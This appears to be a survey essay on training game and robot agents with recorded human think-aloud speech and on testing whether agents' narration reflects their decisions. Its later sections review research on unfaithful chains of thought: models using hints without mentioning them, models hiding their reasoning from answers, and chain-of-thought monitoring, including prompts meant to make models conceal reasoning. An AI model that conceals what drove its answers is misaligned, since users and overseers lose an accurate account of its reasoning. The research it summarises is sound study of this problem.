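The filter probably also keeps thoughts about the next action more often than abstract plans. The developers say it removed a significant amount of abstract reasoning. A player may be thinking about collecting wood to make a pickaxe, but that plan does little to determine the next keypress, so it will often fail the filter. A thought tied directly to the next keypress, such as "Obstacle on the right, move left", will usually pass. Nearly all the agent's printed thoughts in the aeroplane game are of this immediate kind,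 although that game requires little else.

### Thinking at every step, sometimes or never

The developers compared three settings: no thoughts, a thought before every action, and thoughts only at selected steps. The Doom benchmark uses a fast shooting game. In 2048, the player slides numbered tiles together and has to plan several moves ahead.

| When the agent thinks | Minecraft success rate | Doom reward | Time to first checkpoint in a racing game | 2048 score | Average tokens per step |
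|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Never | 55% | 13.2 | 12.4 s | 445 | 22 |
| At every step | 45% | 7.2 | 11.3 s | 986 | 68 |
| At selected steps | 63% | 11.5 | 9.3 s | 924 | 37 |

(The developers' text describes 986 as the average number of tokens per step, but their table lists it as the score for 2048 and gives the tokens separately.)

Thinking at every step more than doubled the agent's score in 2048 but hurt its performance in Minecraft and Doom. The developers blame part of the harm on the agent wrongly concluding that it had reached a goal and then giving up. A wrong thought stays in the agent's history, so later thoughts can build on it. Selective thinking worked best in Minecraft and the racing game and came close to the best in 2048. In Doom the agent did best without thinking, which fits the earlier point about skilled players who act too fast to have anything to say.

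These results support thinking selectively, although the developers report no margins of error. They can't show whether recording people helped. Testing that would require training one agent on the players' speech and another on the same play with machine-written thoughts. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include this comparison.

The developers came closest to testing the effect of human speech in a training plan they abandoned. They trained the agent in stages: silent play, play with synthetic thoughts, play with human speech, and finally general material. This made the final agent worse, so they mixed everything together from the start. They don't report how the agent performed after each stage. Later, adding 200 billion tokens from other games raised success in Minecraft from 42% to 65%, but it also changed the number of games and the amount of play, so the gain can't be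 attributed to the speech.

### Why ByteDance began recording speech

The developers' case for recording people depends on the claim that nobody can accurately reconstruct a player's thoughts afterwards. The two papers they cite for this are also from ByteDance, and both are about agents that operate computers.

The first is *UI-TARS*, from January 2025. Its developers had recordings of people's actions without any speech, so they added thoughts in two stages. In the first stage, they gave a model the person's next action and prompted it to write a thought to go with it, using certain kinds of reasoning such as breaking a task into parts, trying things out and reflecting on mistakes. The model could therefore write a careful deliberation for someone who had clicked "Save" out of habit.

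To counter the bias that comes from knowing the action, the second stage kept only thoughts that the agent had written without seeing the action and that led to the right one. The rule began as a substitute for recorded thoughts, but *Game-TARS* later had recorded thoughts and still needed essentially the same rule. Hiding the action while the agent writes removes one source of bias, but the action still affects the data because the filter uses it to decide which thoughts to keep.

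People wrote some of the thoughts for *UI-TARS*. When the agent made a mistake, annotators supplied the thought and action it should have produced, then showed how to recover from the error. These thoughts are useful to teach, but they don't record what anyone was thinking while doing the task.

The second paper, *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), came out a month before the game agent, and its developers did record speech. They first ran a pilot in which they added reasoning to recorded actions afterwards. They found this ineffective because they could hardly ever recover the original thinking, though they report this in one sentence and give no figures. They then installed a recording tool on annotators' own computers and asked the annotators to think aloud as they worked.

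Some of these annotators were experts, and others were novices who had to work out unfamiliar tasks by exploring, making mistakes and searching the web. Including novices makes sense because people have more to report when they can't rely on habit. As with the game recordings, a language model then edited the transcripts, and the developers varied the wording further and "enriched" the reasoning. Some of the reasoning in the finished data may therefore go beyond what the annotators said.

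In another part of the UI-TARS-2 data, the agent proposed actions together with its reasoning, and an annotator either accepted a suggestion or replaced it with a better thought and action. An annotator in a hurry could accept a suggestion because the action looked right, without agreeing with the reasoning. The data would then include an approved thought that did not reflect the annotator's own thinking.

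On this evidence, the argument against writing thoughts after the fact is good, but few measurements support it. ByteDance did not fully follow the argument itself, since it still trained its game agent on 45 billion tokens of play with thoughts added afterwards.

### Saying it before doing it

Another way to match speech to actions is to have people speak before they act. In *EgoTL*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had 50 volunteers wear cameras while doing household tasks, such as fetching milk from the fridge. Each volunteer stated the task, gave a plan, and then announced every movement before making it, with sentences such as "I am turning right". The dataset contains 400 episodes of two to four minutes each.

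Liu and colleagues used speech recognition that timestamps every word. They started a new clip whenever a silence lasted more than two seconds, and labelled each clip from what the volunteer had just said. Stopping to talk is part of the instructions, so it does no harm here, though it caused trouble in the game recordings. The recordings also keep the real order of words and actions, so nobody has to move a thought to where it seems to belong.

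The speech is less spontaneous because the volunteers practised until they could reliably speak in complete sentences. Most of what they said was about what they were going to do, not why. They gave reasons mainly in the opening plan and when something got in the way. To get more reasons, the researchers told volunteers to introduce at least one obstacle that wasn't in their plan, for example by putting a bag in front of the fridge. But a volunteer who put the bag there herself isn't surprised to find it, so when she explains that she must move it first, she is closer to acting out a change of plan than to actually changing her plan.

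What people say before they act can still preserve information that a later description would lose. Liu and colleagues give the example of someone who says she meant to walk straight ahead, but a chair is in the way, so she will move it. Asked afterwards, she might say only that she moved the chair and carried on. The first version includes the plan she gave up, and an agent that has to deal with blocked paths could learn from that.

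The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text, on about 1,200 questions and answers from the data. On their own test, its average accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 47% to 68%. On questions about what to do in a cluttered scene, it rose from 32% to 75%.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the volunteers' reasoning. The researchers generated most of the questions by fitting the spoken annotations into templates, so training probably also taught the model the style of the test. Its score for estimating walking distance also rose, from 20% to 39%, even though those distances came from software that measured the camera's movement, not from anything people said. The main experiments don't include a version trained on descriptions of the same videos written afterwards, which would have been a useful comparison.

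### Newer agents that manage without speech

Two game agents released soon after *Game-TARS* got their thoughts in other ways. Human players supplied most of the training data for *SIMA 2* (2025), as instructions, images and actions. Google's language model Gemini generated the reasoning and dialogue that taught the agent to connect those actions with words.

*Lumine* (2025), another ByteDance agent, plays the adventure game Genshin Impact. Its developers recorded 2,424 hours of play and filtered this to 1,731 hours for the first stage of training. Human annotators added reasoning to just 15 hours of recordings, less than 1% of that amount. At each step the agent decides whether to write a thought or just act, and it tends to write one when a plan has failed or a task is finished.

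Lumine and *Game-TARS* differ in too many ways for a fair comparison of results. For example, Lumine's developers concentrated on one game, while *Game-TARS* learned from hundreds. Still, Lumine suggests that an agent can learn when to stop and think from a small amount of annotated play. If so, the main reason to record thousands of hours of speech would be to capture what players say, but the editing and filtering in *Game-TARS* make that hard to recover.

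## What an imitator of narration learns and misses

An agent trained on people's speech can learn which features of a scene people mention, how they divide a task into steps, when they stop to think, and how they sound. Some of these habits are more useful than others. Learning to watch the next log may help a Frogger agent play more like a person, while starting sentences with "um" only makes it sound more like a person.

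### Learning which feature matters

Some of the best evidence that explanations can change how an agent chooses comes from odd-one-out puzzles. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, put agents in a virtual room with four objects that varied in features such as colour, texture and shape. One object was the odd one out, the only green one, for instance, and agents earned a reward for picking it. They were trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to earn more reward, rather than by imitation.

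Some agents also had to predict explanations written by a program, such as that a choice was wrong because other objects had the same shape. Those agents solved the puzzles more than 90% of the time. Agents trained without explanations learned only part of the task in a two-dimensional version and did little better than chance in a three-dimensional one.

In another experiment, the correct object during training was unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents couldn't tell from the rewards which feature mattered. During testing, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about a single feature, say shape, chose by that feature more than 85% of the time.

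*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) repeated this with agents that only copied an expert's actions. These agents also chose by whichever feature their training explanations had named. This is closer to learning from people who think aloud, although a program wrote these explanations too.

So learning to explain can change an agent's choices as well as its wording. But the agents learned the *stated* reason. All three features fitted the training actions equally well, so the researchers could change how an agent chose by changing the explanations. If a player goes by colour but sincerely says she goes by shape, an agent trained on her play could learn to go by shape. Training it on games where colour and shape point to different objects would make this less likely, because the agent would have to predict her real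 choices.

The agents also produced their explanations as a separate output, which the part of the network that chose actions never received. In the 2021 experiments, supplying explanations as an input didn't help. An agent can therefore benefit from learning to narrate even if its narration doesn't affect its decisions.

### Whether the words need to make sense

The 2021 agents did not benefit from explanations unrelated to the objects in the room. Newer findings conflict on how broadly this result applies.

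In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) trained robot controllers on recordings that other models had annotated with plans, object positions and upcoming movements. One version learned to write this reasoning before acting, but some of its training examples left the reasoning out so that it could also act without it. On 90 simulated tasks, it succeeded 89.4% of the time with the reasoning switched off, close to the 90.8% of a version that always reasoned first. Both did better than a network trained on actions alone. A version with meaningless filler in place of the reasoning did 3.8% worse than that network on average.

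In simulation, therefore, most of the benefit came from learning to produce meaningful reasoning, and little came from producing it during the task. On more varied tasks with a real robot, producing the reasoning during the task did help, mainly because the robot picked up the wrong object less often and hit fewer obstacles.

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) reports nearly the opposite about content. Networks learned to write out a formal solver's steps before giving a solution. Those trained on steps unrelated to the problem did about as well as those trained on correct steps, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Even networks trained on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid ones and still reached the right answer.

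Writing anything before the answer may help a network by giving it more computation, but then the filler should have helped the robots too, and it didn't. The results may disagree because the tasks or the sizes of the networks differed. A better score after training on speech doesn't establish that an agent reasons as the speakers did.

### Steps, pauses and manner

Speech recorded during a task can show where one step ends and the next begins. In *EgoTL*, Lulin Liu and colleagues print three descriptions of a person putting a box of biscuits in the fridge. Someone describing the task afterwards lists the movements in order. A model that watched the video adds details such as looking for "a suitable spot" on the shelves. The person who spoke during the task starts with a plan to leave the room, walk to the kitchen, open the fridge, put the box inside and close the fridge. When they reach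 a closed door, they say they are opening it because it blocks the way. An agent could learn from this that opening the door serves the larger plan and is unnecessary when the door is already open.

The timing of speech is less reliable. People tend to say more when something unexpected happens, and an agent could learn to pause for thought at similar moments. But the household volunteers and ByteDance's players also followed rules about when to talk, so an agent trained on their recordings partly learns those rules.

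Language models don't imitate the manner of people thinking aloud well unless they are trained to, though manner should be the easiest thing to imitate. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) used 630 remarks from ten students thinking aloud over chemistry problems. They asked GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to act as a novice and produce the student's next remark. The model's remarks were much longer than the students' and stuck more closely to what came before. After one student said only "Two atoms", the model began, "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step," and worked through the whole problem. It did much the same after a student asked for a hint.

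The model also overestimated the students. On average it gave them a 69% chance of getting the next step right, but they did so about 36% of the time. When it had more information about the problem and the student's earlier attempts, its estimate rose to 83%. Asking for a yes or no reduced the error considerably, so part of the overconfidence came from how the researchers asked the question.

Borchers and colleagues blame training data full of polished, expert solutions. The post-training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant could also contribute. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that this training makes models worse at predicting people's behaviour in psychology experiments. If so, developers who use an assistant to tidy up players' transcripts may also remove the hesitations and gaps that make the speech informative.

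Training on real think-aloud speech would probably make a model sound more like a student, and Borchers and colleagues think such training is likely necessary. But a student says "six, maybe?" because she isn't sure, and a model trained on her speech could learn to write the same words in the same places even if it can already solve the problem. A teacher who used those words to predict where the model would go wrong would misjudge it.

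### What 144 finished games leave out

Shuzhi Liu and colleagues took more care than most to capture live thinking when they recorded people playing ARC-AGI-3. They recruited paid players online and gave them ten minutes to finish a practice game while thinking aloud. Those who succeeded could play three more games, with up to an hour for each. The instructions told players to put detailed speech ahead of speed, and a reminder appeared after about ten seconds of silence. The dataset contains 144 completed games from 64 people, with 136,876 actions, or about 950 per game.

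The researchers listed 354 rules that players could discover across the 25 games. They had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol mark where a player's words or actions showed that she had understood each rule. When they checked 100 of these marks by hand, 97 were correct.

They compared the players with language-model agents on the same games, using records that other developers had published. The figures below come from 119 successful runs by agents with a *harness*, software that helps a model with tasks such as remembering and planning.

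| | People | Language-model agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Games with a rough, qualitative description of a rule | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Games with an analogy to something outside the game | 25.7% | 21.8% |
| Information-seeking actions: exploring without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Information-seeking actions: testing a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Information-seeking actions: looking into a surprise | 9.8% | 4.8% |
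| Information-seeking actions: several of these at once | 0.1% | 35.5% |
| Wrong conclusions about rules | 15 | 593 |

One player said that an enemy was following her path, and she planned to lead it on a detour, without saying how far behind it was. An imitator of the player would learn a rule good enough for planning a detour, but would have to get the timing from her actions. An agent, however, recorded an enemy's route as five row coordinates and noted that a round trip took eight moves. This difference in precision may partly reflect the medium, since few people would read out coordinates while playing, whereas the agents' records include notes and code.

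The gap in exploring without a hypothesis is also uncertain. More than a third of the agents' information-seeking actions had several purposes, and some of those probably included such exploration. If all of them did, the agents' total would be 46.2%, slightly above the players' 40.6%.

The largest difference is in wrong conclusions, with about one for every ten human games and five for every agent run. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because agents write down explicit claims that a researcher can check, while people may not voice every change in their understanding. They call all these comparisons descriptive because they couldn't control the models' settings or how much of each model's reasoning was public. Whatever the cause, the human recordings give a developer few examples for training an imitator, with only 15 identified cases of someone believing a false rule and 11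 of someone correcting it.

The record often doesn't show whether players understood a rule. They encountered 98.4% of the main rules in the levels they reached, but there was enough evidence that they had understood a rule in only 78.1% of cases. Of 1,057 completed levels, only 228 had such evidence for every main rule up to that point. Players may have understood more than they said, or they may have completed some levels without understanding everything.

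The agents show that a sparse record can be misleading. In a standard setup, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 12 of the 25 games, and its record gave evidence that it understood 77.5% of the rules. In a setup that preserved more of its reasoning between steps, it completed all 25 games, but its record gave evidence of understanding for only 41.2% of the rules.

The human recordings also leave out failed games. People made 1,002 attempts that didn't work and recovered from 916 of them. This 91% recovery rate is partly due to selection, because a player who never recovered wouldn't have finished the game. An imitator would get many examples of setbacks followed by success, but none of players who stayed stuck or sensibly gave up.

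### When the scene already settles the move

Even perfect recordings may not teach an agent to use what it says. A player might be recorded 1,000 times at a locked red door, holding a red key and a blue key. Every time, she uses the red key, which opens the door. In 700 of the recordings she says "red key for the red door", and in the other 300 she says "I wonder what's in here".

One agent reads its own words before choosing a key, and another ignores them. Both can learn to produce the two sentences in a 70:30 ratio and always use the red key. Each then has an average loss of 0.61 on the choice of sentence and zero on the action. Both imitate perfectly, so the training data doesn't favour the agent that reads its words.

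The general result uses *entropy*, written $H$, which measures how unpredictable something is. For an observation $o$, words $w$ and action $a$, the lowest average action loss is $H(a \mid o)$ without the words and $H(a \mid o, w)$ with them. The most that the words can take off the loss is therefore

$$H(a \mid o) - H(a \mid o, w) \le \min\{H(a \mid o),\; H(w \mid o)\}$$

At the red door, $H(a \mid o)$ is zero, so the words can't help. They also can't help if the scene determines them, because they tell the agent nothing new. When the action is nearly certain, the words can help only a little. If players turn left at a fork 95% of the time, hearing their thoughts can reduce the average loss by at most 0.20, compared with 0.69 at a fork where they go each way equally often.

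In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this effect in robots that follow written instructions. They trained a robot controller that received only camera images, not the instructions. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated tasks, close to the 47.8% for a controller that also received the instructions, because each scene usually implied the task. But in a test where the same scene could go with instructions to put a bowl in a drawer or on a stove, success was 9.8% without instructions and 97.4% with them.

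The first comparison shows that the words were unnecessary, but not that the trained controller ignored them. *APT* (2026) derives a similar bound and argues that training tends to produce a policy that ignores the words, because a policy based on vision alone is simpler. The 97.4% result is more encouraging because it shows that ordinary training can teach a network to use words when the task requires them.

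Lian and colleagues add a training term that rewards actions that let the network infer the instruction. This raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5% on another set of tasks. A similar term could tie an agent's actions more closely to its narration, but it would do so even when the narration didn't give the player's real reason.

### The player who remembers the key

Words are most useful to an imitator when they reveal something it can't get from the scene. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), for example, language models predicted people's next messages to a chatbot better when given those people's reports of what they were thinking along with the conversation. But an agent that has to produce such words itself may claim knowledge it doesn't have.

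Suppose a door opens with either a brass key or a silver key, but not both, and the player has one of each. Each key is right for half the doors. The player has opened this door in an earlier game and remembers which key worked 90% of the time. The lock is stiff, so the right key turns only half the time, and the wrong key never turns. The agent sees only the current game.

In the recordings, players say "it's the brass one" half the time and then try the brass key. A perfect imitator does the same, but it is guessing. If the brass key doesn't turn, a player with a good memory should blame the stiff lock and try again, but the imitator should switch to the silver key because it was only guessing.

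| Failed attempts with the brass key | Chance that brass is right, if the speaker remembered | Chance that brass is right, if the speaker guessed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 90% | 50% |
| 1 | 82% | 33% |
| 2 | 69% | 20% |
| 3 | 53% | 11% |
| 4 | 36% | 6% |

A sensible player would try the brass key four times before switching. An agent that copies her faithfully will do the same, because it treats its own guess about the key as something she remembered.

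Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this error *self-delusion*. When an expert says "brass", her words are evidence about the door because her knowledge produced them. When the agent says it without that knowledge, the words are no evidence at all. With $k$ for the right key, and $\text{do}(w)$ meaning that the agent produced the words itself, the correct inference is

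$$P(k \mid \text{do}(w)) = P(k)$$

For the brass key this is 50%, whereas a model that takes the words at face value uses $P(k \mid w)$, which is 90%.

Ortega and colleagues show the effect in a game with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out on 75% of pulls and the others on 25%, and an expert who knows the best arm chooses it 60% of the time. They simulated an imitator that counted its own choices as the expert's, and it settled on a poor arm in two of three runs. In one of these, it pulled that arm 19 times out of 20 and won only five times. An imitator that learned only from the payouts found the best arm by the end of each of its three runs.

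Language models run the same risk because the text they write becomes part of their input. The *Game-TARS* agent, which sometimes wrongly concluded that it had reached its goal and gave up, may have made a similar mistake. The difference is small when the scene reveals what the expert knew. If the lock were visibly made of brass, the agent would not need to guess.

One remedy is to let the agent act and then ask an expert who knows the answer what she would have done, but this requires an expert on hand during training. Recordings alone don't solve the problem in general. If the player used the brass key and the agent picks the silver one, the recording can't show what would have happened next. Ortega and colleagues argue that more recordings wouldn't help, since they would contain the same hidden knowledge.

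Thought Cloning's method of gradually replacing recorded thoughts with the agent's own would stop the delusion here, but the agent would then do best to ignore its own words. If it says "silver" at random while still having to predict the player's action, its words match her key only half the time, so they don't help it predict. It would end up like the agent at the red door, whose words don't affect its actions.

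A better approach is to record players who don't know the answer either. In their 2023 paper, Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to copy an expert who changed each of five variables to see what it affected, then used the results to reach a goal. Variable D never affected variable E in the training recordings. When it did in testing, the agents discovered the link by experimenting as they had learned to do, and earned close to the best possible reward.

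The systems in these tests were small, the expert was a program, and the supply of recordings was effectively unlimited. Lampinen and colleagues also say that hidden influences are still a problem for imitators. But their result suggests that an agent could learn more from a newcomer who says "I'll try brass first, and if it doesn't turn I'll try silver" than from someone who remembers which key works.

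### When reasons should transfer

An agent is most likely to learn a player's reasons by imitation when she mentions something that actually affected her choice and that the agent can observe or find out. "Brass, because the lock is brass" meets this condition if the agent can see the lock, while "Brass, I remember this one" meets it only if the agent's input includes the earlier game.

The recordings also need similar-looking situations in which players act differently and say why. A million more examples of the red door would add nothing. But if some players go left at a fork for food and others go right for shelter, their words help predict which way they turn, so training rewards the agent for using them. Some of these situations should also separate the reasons people give from other likely causes, for example by putting the right colour and the right shape on different objects.

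Finally, each remark has to stay after the evidence that prompted it. Suppose a player tries the brass key twice, gives up on it, says "silver, then", and opens the door with the silver key. If an editing program moves her remark to the start so that it reads as a tidier plan, the agent will learn to announce the answer before it has tried either key. Cutting the two failed turns would do the same damage, because those failures are her reason for choosing silver.

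## Testing whether narration reflects the decision

Training on recorded speech can encourage an agent to use its words in making decisions, but only an experiment on the finished agent can show whether it does. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed way to run such an experiment. Researchers had invented their own tests, often without stating the assumptions behind them. One such assumption is that two models that always make the same decisions must reason in the same way, so an explainer is unfaithful if it explains them differently. A Frogger explainer would pass this test because it gives the same sentence for a Q-learning program and its lookup-table copy, so a reader can't tell from the sentence which of them is playing.

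Narrower claims are easier to test. If a Frogger agent writes "the left log is longer, so go left" and moves left, a reader might conclude that the sentence helped cause the move, that the log's length influenced the move, or that the frog would have gone elsewhere if the log had been shorter. Each of these claims can be true without the others.

A program might always jump to the nearest log, with an explainer that writes "I went for the nearest log" afterwards. The explanation gives the real reason for the jump, and a reader who believes it can predict the next one, but deleting it would not change the move. Conversely, an agent may always follow its written thought, while something it never mentions determines what it writes. A thought such as "that log looks good" may also affect the move and still be useless for prediction, because a reader can't tell from it which logs the agent would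 reject.

### Three tests on one frog

In a hypothetical example, a think-then-act Frogger agent has reached the river. It could justify choosing either log, because the left one is longer and the right one is closer. The players it learned from tended to drift left after a near miss with a car, though they never mentioned it, and the agent has picked up this habit. All the figures that follow are invented.

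To test whether an agent's written thoughts influence its actions, a developer collects boards on which the agent wrote "the left log is longer, so go left". She keeps each board fixed, changes the thought, and lets the agent choose again.

| Thought supplied | Frog moves left |
|---|---:|
| The agent's own thought | 90% |
| The same thought, reworded | 88% |
| No thought | 60% |
| "The right log is closer, so go right" | 20% |

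The reworded thought serves as a control, because a network may react to any unfamiliar text, whatever it means. Comparing the reworded thought with the contradictory one gives an effect of 68 percentage points for the meaning. The result for the missing thought is harder to interpret, because an agent that has always had a thought to work with may malfunction without one.

The second test changes a hidden influence and watches the words. The developer runs each board twice, once with a car that narrowly misses the frog just before it reaches the river, and once without the car. The logs are identical in both runs. Without the near miss, the agent writes the "left" thought 50% of the time. With it, the figure is 80%. Since the frog moves left 90% of the time after a "left" thought and 20% of the time after a "right" one, the near miss raises the share of left moves from 55% to 76%:

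$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76$$

Only 2% of the thoughts mention the car, so the agent fails the second test, though it passes the first. Its remark about the longer log is true and affects the move, but leaves out why the agent wrote it instead of the other one.

For the third test, the developer shows people a board on which the frog moved left after a near miss. She then changes something and asks them which way the frog will go. Half of them also see the agent's thought.

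| Change to the board | Correct predictions without the thought | Correct predictions with the thought |
|---|---:|---:|
| Left log is now as short as the right one | 50% | 75% |
| The near miss doesn't happen | 55% | 55% |

The thought helps when the log changes, because readers learned from it that length mattered. It doesn't help when the car disappears, because both groups expect the frog to go left again and are right only when it does. A developer who never thought of removing the car would report a gain of 25 points and miss the habit.

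The editing test makes sense only for cloned thoughts, because a rationale comes too late to affect the move it describes. It could affect later moves if the system fed its rationales back to the policy. The other two tests work for both kinds of narration. To test rationales, the developer should vary the policy's inputs, including any that the explainer doesn't receive. If an explainer has no information about the car, its rationales can't reflect the car's influence, and the test should reveal that.

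### Editing a language model's reasoning

Much of the evidence from the editing test comes from language models that answer questions. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter model questions from eight multiple-choice tests and collected 100 chains of thought for each question. They then cut the chains off at different points, or had another model insert a mistake and let the first model continue from there.

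In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to find the share of the whole population with at least four, and it correctly worked out 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed the 24% to 20%, the working led to 6%, which wasn't among the options, and the model chose 4.67%. Its answer clearly depended on the written working.

That was typical of AQuA, the set of algebra problems this question came from, where having the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school-level science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. The model already got 96% of the easiest set right without writing out any reasoning, so it rarely needed the chain there.

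Answers can depend on a chain of thought that barely improves them, though. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, chains of thought raised accuracy by only about one point, yet the answers depended on them more than on any other test except AQuA. A gain in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent's decisions depend on its narration.

Lanham and colleagues also tested two less obvious ways a chain could mislead. The text might help only by giving the model more computation, or its exact phrasing might carry information that a reader would miss. Replacing the chains with rows of dots didn't raise accuracy above that of direct answers, and rewording them left performance about the same, so neither explanation fits. They present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, and don't claim that a chain that passes is faithful. They also report that larger, more capable models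 produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, possibly because these models can answer more of the questions without writing out any reasoning.

### Hints that models use and don't mention

The second test has a longer history of bad results. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues compared similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the feature changed the models' final answers but didn't appear in their chains of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues found the same kind of omission in reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering.

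In the usual version of the test, a researcher adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is (A). If the model switches to (A), the researcher checks whether it mentioned the professor. Reasoning models mention such hints more often than ordinary assistants do. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, the reasoning model QwQ 32B mentioned the professor 81.7% of the time, compared with 43.9% for Qwen 2.5 72B, a larger model without reasoning training.

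Two studies from 2026 separate what a model writes while thinking from what it tells the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) looked at cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 87.8% of their thinking but only 32.8% of their visible answers. Since just 0.5% of cases had an acknowledgement in the answer alone, the overlap works out like this:

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of influenced cases |
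|---|---:|
| Thinking and answer | about 32% |
| Thinking only | about 55% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | about 12% |

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports even larger gaps in three models. One, GPT-OSS-120B, acknowledged hints in 93% of its thinking and none of its answers. The thinking resembles a cloned thought, because the model writes it before it answers. The answer is closer to a rationale, and a user who reads only the answer would miss most of the acknowledgments.

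These percentages are less precise than they look. When *Lie to Me* scored its results with two automatic graders, one classified 69.7% of cases as faithful and the other 82.6%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* checked for keywords connected with the hint, but a model's output can mention the professor without indicating that he changed the answer.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) combined the two tests. The experimenters inserted a sentence into the model's thinking that told it to leave something out and gave a reason. One such sentence told it to avoid mentioning Einstein because "his name has been co-opted by pseudo-scientific groups". The inserted thoughts changed the output, so the thinking passed the editing test, but the models' later accounts didn't mention what had influenced them.

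### What an omission proves

Reasoning that fails to mention a hint can still be true in what it does say. The frog's thought about the longer log left out the car, but it was both true and influential. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes this objection to hint tests and proposes replacing the whole chain of thought that omitted the hint with three dots, then checking whether the answer changes. If it does, the chain played some part in the answer despite the omission.

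METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, gives a stronger reply in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It points out that the usual hints are very easy to use. A model can understand "the answer is (A)" without writing anything, so there is no strong reason for the hint to appear in its chain of thought. It should be much harder for a model to leave out reasoning that it can't do without writing.

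To test this, METR took maths problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts and added clues of varying difficulty. One clue was an email exchange about a donkey eating pasta. It contained a brainteaser, and adding four to the brainteaser's solution gave the answer to the maths problem. METR also measured how well each model could solve the clues without a chain of thought.

METR scored the results by two standards. The strict standard required the model to acknowledge the clue. The relaxed one also accepted a chain of thought that showed every major step of working out the clue. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then wondered what 16 plus 7 was. This fails the strict standard because the model invents a dream instead of acknowledging the clue, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows all the arithmetic.

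The models weren't reliably faithful by the strict standard, even on complex clues. By the relaxed standard, METR found only three plausible failures in 21,272 runs where the models needed a chain of thought to use the clue. A separate model, which read the chains without knowing whether there had been a clue, detected 99.3% of the runs that used one. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs in which the original model had solved the problem itself.

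The models often ignored the clues, so METR wrote what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use them. This prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often. METR tried other prompts designed to make models hide their reasoning, and says that its results held up against modest attempts of this kind.

I think METR is right about reasoning that a model has to work out in writing, but a reader wants more than that from an explanation. From the dream, she would learn how the model calculated 23 but get a false idea of where the numbers came from. METR's argument also doesn't cover influences like the frog's habit of drifting left, which takes no working out, so the agent can follow it without writing anything.

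### Whether readers can predict the next case

Jacovi and Goldberg describe an early form of the third test, in which people see an input and an explanation and guess the model's decision. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) extends this test to new inputs and scores each explanation on generality, since a good explanation should apply to more than one case, and on precision, which is how well the reader's expectations match the model's behaviour. For example, "I went left because the left log was longer" lets a reader predict the model's move on any board with two logs, while "I went left because this was the right move here" allows almost no predictions.

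People can often guess what a model will do without seeing its explanation, so the test needs a baseline. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, and guesses how the model will answer the changed one. It then guesses again with the explanation added. The difference between the two scores measures how much the explanation helped. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar two-phase design with both people and language models as predictors.

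Jacovi and Goldberg warn against treating better performance by users as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Asking about changed situations makes such accidental success less likely but doesn't rule it out. If a Q-learning program happens to jump to the nearest log every time, "it goes for the nearest log" predicts its moves perfectly, even if the program doesn't represent distance.

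### Driving models that state one thing and do another

Developers of self-driving cars have a practical reason to run these tests. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) counted 27 recent papers on autonomous systems that used chains of thought and found that 17 presented the chain as a way to make the model interpretable.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested this by training several versions of a driving model. Their training data contained about 50,000 driving scenes with reasoning that GPT-4.1 wrote after seeing the path the human driver went on to take. That reasoning therefore resembles a rationale written after the decision, even though the trained model writes its reasoning before its plan. The scores below, out of 100, are for planning three seconds ahead.

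| Version of the model | Planning score |
|---|---:|
| Trained with reasoning, images and data about the car's motion and route | 92.6 |
| Trained without reasoning | 92.6 |
| Trained without reasoning or images | 92.9 |
| Trained with reasoning and images, but without the motion and route data | 54.6 |
| First version, with a contradictory decision swapped into its reasoning | 92.4 |

A model that could not see did as well as one that could see and reason. This partly reflects the benchmark, since a car's speed and recent path largely determine where it will be in three seconds. As in the example of the locked red door, words could add little. The last row is more direct evidence that the network did not follow its stated decision, because it comes from the same trained network, which should have planned noticeably worse if it had.

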